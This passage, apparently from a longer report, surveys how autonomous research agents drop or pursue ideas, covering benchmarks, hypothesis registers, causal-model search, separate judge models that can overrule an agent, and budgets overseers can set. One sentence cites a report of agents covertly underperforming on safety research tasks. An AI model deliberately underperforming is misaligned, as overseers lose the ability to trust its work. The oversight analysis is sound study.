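The order of the stages makes it easy to miss the pair in the example, a higher learning rate combined with normalization. In the second stage, the agent tunes the learning rate for the original recipe and rejects the higher value. In the third stage, it may try normalization, but at the learning rate chosen without it. Unless the agent then retunes the learning rate, it never tests the two changes together.

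The system drops versions of an experiment much more readily than the research question itself. The main idea of one of its papers was a penalty meant to help networks combine familiar parts in new ways. The penalty brought no significant improvement, but the system used up its budget and wrote up the negative result, and the paper passed peer review at a workshop.

*FML-bench* compared six agents, giving each one three attempts at every task and 100 experiments per attempt. Tree search and keep-or-discard did about equally well on average. AI Scientist-v2, which uses tree search, improved on the baseline by an average of 0.193, and autoresearch, which uses keep-or-discard, by 0.192, where 1 usually represents the full possible range of the score. Autoresearch ranked first on tasks where improvements were common and last on tasks where they were rare.

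*FML-bench* then introduces an agent that follows autoresearch's rule until its score has stalled for a set number of experiments, then returns to several of the best earlier versions and develops them in parallel. It averaged 0.208. The design is sensible, but scores varied a lot between attempts. Their spread implies a standard error of about 0.017 for the difference between the first two agents, so a lead of 0.015 could easily be luck.

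### Archives that keep weaker versions

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, describe a coding agent that rewrites its own code and tests each new version on programming tasks. The system archives nearly every version, discarding only those that fail to run or can no longer edit code. When it chooses a version to modify next, it favours those with high scores and few descendants, but every archived version has some chance of being chosen. If the selection weight were simply the score divided by one plus the number of descendants, a simplification of the actual rule, a version that solves 50% of the tasks and has nine descendants would get a weight of 5, while one that solves 25% and has none would get 25.

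Over 80 rounds, the share of problems solved on SWE-bench, a set of real software tasks, rose from 20% to 50%. A comparison system without an archive did worse, but it always built on its most recent version, even when the last change had done harm. The result therefore supports being able to go back to an earlier version, though it doesn't show that keeping weaker versions works better than keeping only the best one, as autoresearch does. *Hyperagents* (2026), a follow-up, uses the same kind of comparison.

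An archive would keep the higher learning rate available, but the agent would still be unlikely to combine it with normalization, which is what succeeds. If the version with the higher rate has a one in forty chance of being selected in each round, and the model then has a one in twenty chance of adding normalization, the agent would try the combination this way in only about 10% of 80-round runs. It would do better if it knew why the higher rate had failed.

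### Recording why an idea failed

*Toward Auditable AI Scientists* introduced the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol in July 2026. The protocol requires the agent to keep a register of its hypotheses. The agent gives each hypothesis a probability of being true and may change it only by attaching evidence. If the evidence comes from a computation or analysis, the agent must also certify that the test was set up properly and gave a valid result. It can mark a hypothesis as supported only if the probability is 0.8 or above, and as refuted only if it is 0.2 or below. It can also mark a hypothesis as dormant, with a reason, but nobody can delete an entry.

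The register lets an overseer check whether the agent's probabilities follow Bayes' rule, which isn't guaranteed because the agent chooses them itself. In one run, the agent lowered a hypothesis's probability from 0.35 to 0.16 after a single piece of evidence. A null result would justify that drop if the test had a power of about two-thirds and a false-positive rate of 5%. If the test had much less power, the agent lowered the probability too far.

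The trial used three questions about which crystal structures a fixed model of atomic forces predicts to be most stable, and why. It compared the agent with a register to one that had the same language model and scientific tools and made plans but had no register, with three runs of each agent. The agent without the register spent 83% of its steps on tests and none on updating a stated belief, while the agent with the register did make updates. This difference is partly built into the measure, because only using the register counts as an update. The trial did not compare the accuracy of the agents' answers.

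"Supported" was the most common final verdict on all three questions, and no hypothesis that started above 0.7 ended below 0.5. The agent may have been right about those hypotheses, or it may not have tested them hard enough, and the paper acknowledges both possibilities. Hypotheses the agent made by merging earlier ones started at 0.81 on average, already above the threshold for support. If a merged hypothesis includes every claim from the hypotheses it combines, it can't be more probable than the least probable of them, so such high starting values need a good explanation.

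Weaker models also used the register less well, which fits the earlier finding that harnesses explain little of an agent's performance. GPT-5.4-mini left 36% of its hypotheses without a verdict. In one run, GPT-4.1 proposed three hypotheses and ran computations but never attached the results to any of them.

Under this protocol, the agent in the example could correctly mark "a higher learning rate lowers the loss" as refuted. Because the protocol allows refuted hypotheses as parents, the agent could then merge that entry with the one on normalization into a new hypothesis about the two together, but only if it thought to do so.

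Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EvoSCM*, go further and represent each hypothesis as a causal model, a set of equations for what affects what. The agent keeps six rival models and works in rounds:

1. It looks for an experiment on which the models disagree most, and records what each one predicts.
2. It runs the experiment and writes down, in words, what each model got wrong.
3. It changes as little of the model as it can, trying new parameter values or equations before it adds a cause or a hidden variable.
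4. It checks the revised model against all earlier results and discards it if it now contradicts one of them.

In one simulated world, the agent began with a force that weakens in proportion to distance. This model predicted too strong a force at middle distances, so the agent added a term that weakens it further. Errors remained at short distances until the agent changed how distance enters the formula. Each failure pointed to a different part of the model, and the agent kept the rest.

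On 22 simulated worlds with unfamiliar physics, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 56% of single attempts with EvoSCM and 7% without it. Zhao's team also removed parts of the method one at a time and graded the agents' explanations:

| Version | Explanation score |
|---|---|
| Full method | 75% |
| Agent rewrites models freely, without the set kinds of edit | 71% |
| One hypothesis instead of six | 63% |
| Hypotheses in ordinary prose | 48% |
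| Random experiments | 47% |

Tracing a failure to one part of a model therefore helped only a little, far less than choosing experiments that separate the rival models. This supports the earlier advice to record each explanation's prediction before a test. In the training example, a model in which the learning rate's effect depends on normalization would predict a very different result for a run with both changes than a model without that dependence. The agent would choose that run, provided one of its six models included the dependence.

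All of these tests were simulations, and none of EvoSCM's edits covers a broken experiment, such as one with a bug in its code. The results therefore don't show how well the method would work when an experiment is broken.

### Letting a separate process decide

*Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (Srinivasan and Paragiri, 2026) argues that the agent that produced a result should not decide whether to accept it. In its design, when an experiment finishes, a monitoring program sends a summary to a second language model, which acts as a judge. The monitor can then reject a version that the agent wanted to accept, or send the agent back to work after it has declared the task finished. An instruction in the agent's prompt can't restart the agent once it has stopped.

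They tested this on a model that predicts how much land burns in different regions. One run produced two serious candidates. The more aggressive one had the higher overall score, 0.6774 against 0.6767, a difference within the noise. But it lowered the score for boreal forest by 0.086, compared with 0.004 for the gentler one. The judge rejected the aggressive version, and the gentler one was accepted. An average can hide a partial success just as it can hide a failure, so an agent should also check the scores that make up the average before it drops an idea.

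In another run, the monitor stopped the agent from finishing and made it try combinations it had not yet tested, which is what the pair in the example needs. The extra work did not produce an improvement, and the run kept its baseline.

Srinivasan and Paragiri compared the monitored agent with two versions that had only a prompt, but they present the fire result as a single clean case and don't report how often the monitor improved an outcome. In every recorded case where the monitor intervened against stopping, it prolonged the search, so the trial provides little evidence about whether a judge can end a hopeless direction in time. The judge and the agent were both GPT-5.5, so although the judge had no earlier decision to defend, it probably shared the agent's prior beliefs.

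Other designs give the separate process different powers. In *The Between-Round Decision in Autonomous Research* (2026), a controller reads the record of the whole run and chooses whether to refine the best version, add a new mechanism to it, restart from the baseline, or stop. It cannot resume an old branch. *CytoCoScientist* (2026), a biology system, stores old branches outside the agent's limited working memory so that the agent can return to them, and it checks any request to finish. Both control what the agent works on, unlike the 48-hour gate in the Princeton runs.

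### What an overseer can ask for

A failure report should let somebody else judge the decision without repeating the work. For the higher learning rate, it might look like this:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The higher rate lowers the loss by at least 0.010 with this saved version of the recipe |
| Code check | Restoring the old rate gives the old loss again |
| Noise | Standard deviation of 0.008 between seeds |
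| Power | 90% for a gain of 0.010, with 11 seeds per recipe |
| Result | Loss higher by 0.020 (95% interval 0.013 to 0.027) |
| Suspected cause | Training became unstable |
| Verdict | Refuted for this recipe |
| Reopen if | The recipe gains something that limits the size of updates |

The agent did everything right in this report, but it would still have lost a useful idea without the last line, which tells it to try the two changes together when it tests normalization, before discarding either. The verdict should have at least two alternatives, "inconclusive" and "not worth the cost", and should be "inconclusive" if the report omits the code check, noise or power. None of the trials above tested whether reports like this lead to better decisions, but most of the entries take little extra computing because the agent needs the same runs to reach a sound verdict.

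An agent that tries 83 changes in one run has to be able to drop individual changes without approval, since no person could review them all. Abandoning a whole direction is rarer and matters more, so a person or a fresh agent should confirm it. An agent may also drop work for reasons other than the evidence, as OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026).

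Continuing a direction should need approval, just as starting one does. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) includes a procedure in which an agent commits to a direction for 60 time steps. The agent can then extend that direction just by saying it will, but it needs a new proposal and approval to switch. This prevents aimless switching but makes persisting the easier choice. The cash-rich drug companies that kept weak projects going are a reason to prefer the opposite default, in which the budget runs out unless the agent makes a case for more.

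To set the budget, an overseer can start from the smallest gain worth having. For a 90% chance of detecting a gain at the usual 5% level, each recipe needs about

17 × (noise / gain)²

runs, where the noise is the standard deviation between seeds. With noise of 0.008 and a gain of 0.010, that is 11 runs per recipe, or 22 in all. Trying five learning rates for each recipe adds ten runs, and checking the code might add four. At $5 a run, the 36 runs cost $180. If the method has a one in ten chance of saving $5,000, as in the earlier example, this is worth paying. Detecting a gain of 0.005 would take 44 runs per recipe and about $510 in total, which is more than the expected saving of $500. The overseer should then look for a cheaper test or not start.

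A direction with many small experiments also needs a limit on consecutive failures. Karpathy's agent kept about 18% of its changes. At that rate, 15 consecutive failures would happen by chance only about 5% of the time, so they suggest the easy gains are gone. If only one change in twenty normally succeeds, it takes about 58 consecutive failures to provide similar evidence. An overseer who wants to check after every test can use e-values instead. Reaching the limit is a reason to search more widely or spend the money on another direction.

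Any target also needs a margin for noise. *AutoResearch* (2026), which describes a different system from Karpathy's, gave an agent targets for three public data-science problems. The agent scaled up its work on the first, kept revising its approach to the second, and stopped the third when its gains shrank below the target, keeping the negative result on record. Nobody knows whether stopping was right, because no comparison run continued the third problem. On the first problem, predicting who survived the Titanic, accuracy rose from 0.822 to 0.843 and passed the target of 0.830. But the public training data cover only 891 passengers, so the accuracy has a standard error of about 0.012, nearly as large as the 0.013 margin over the target. An overseer could have required a score of 0.850 before allowing a larger run, or required a test on new data first.
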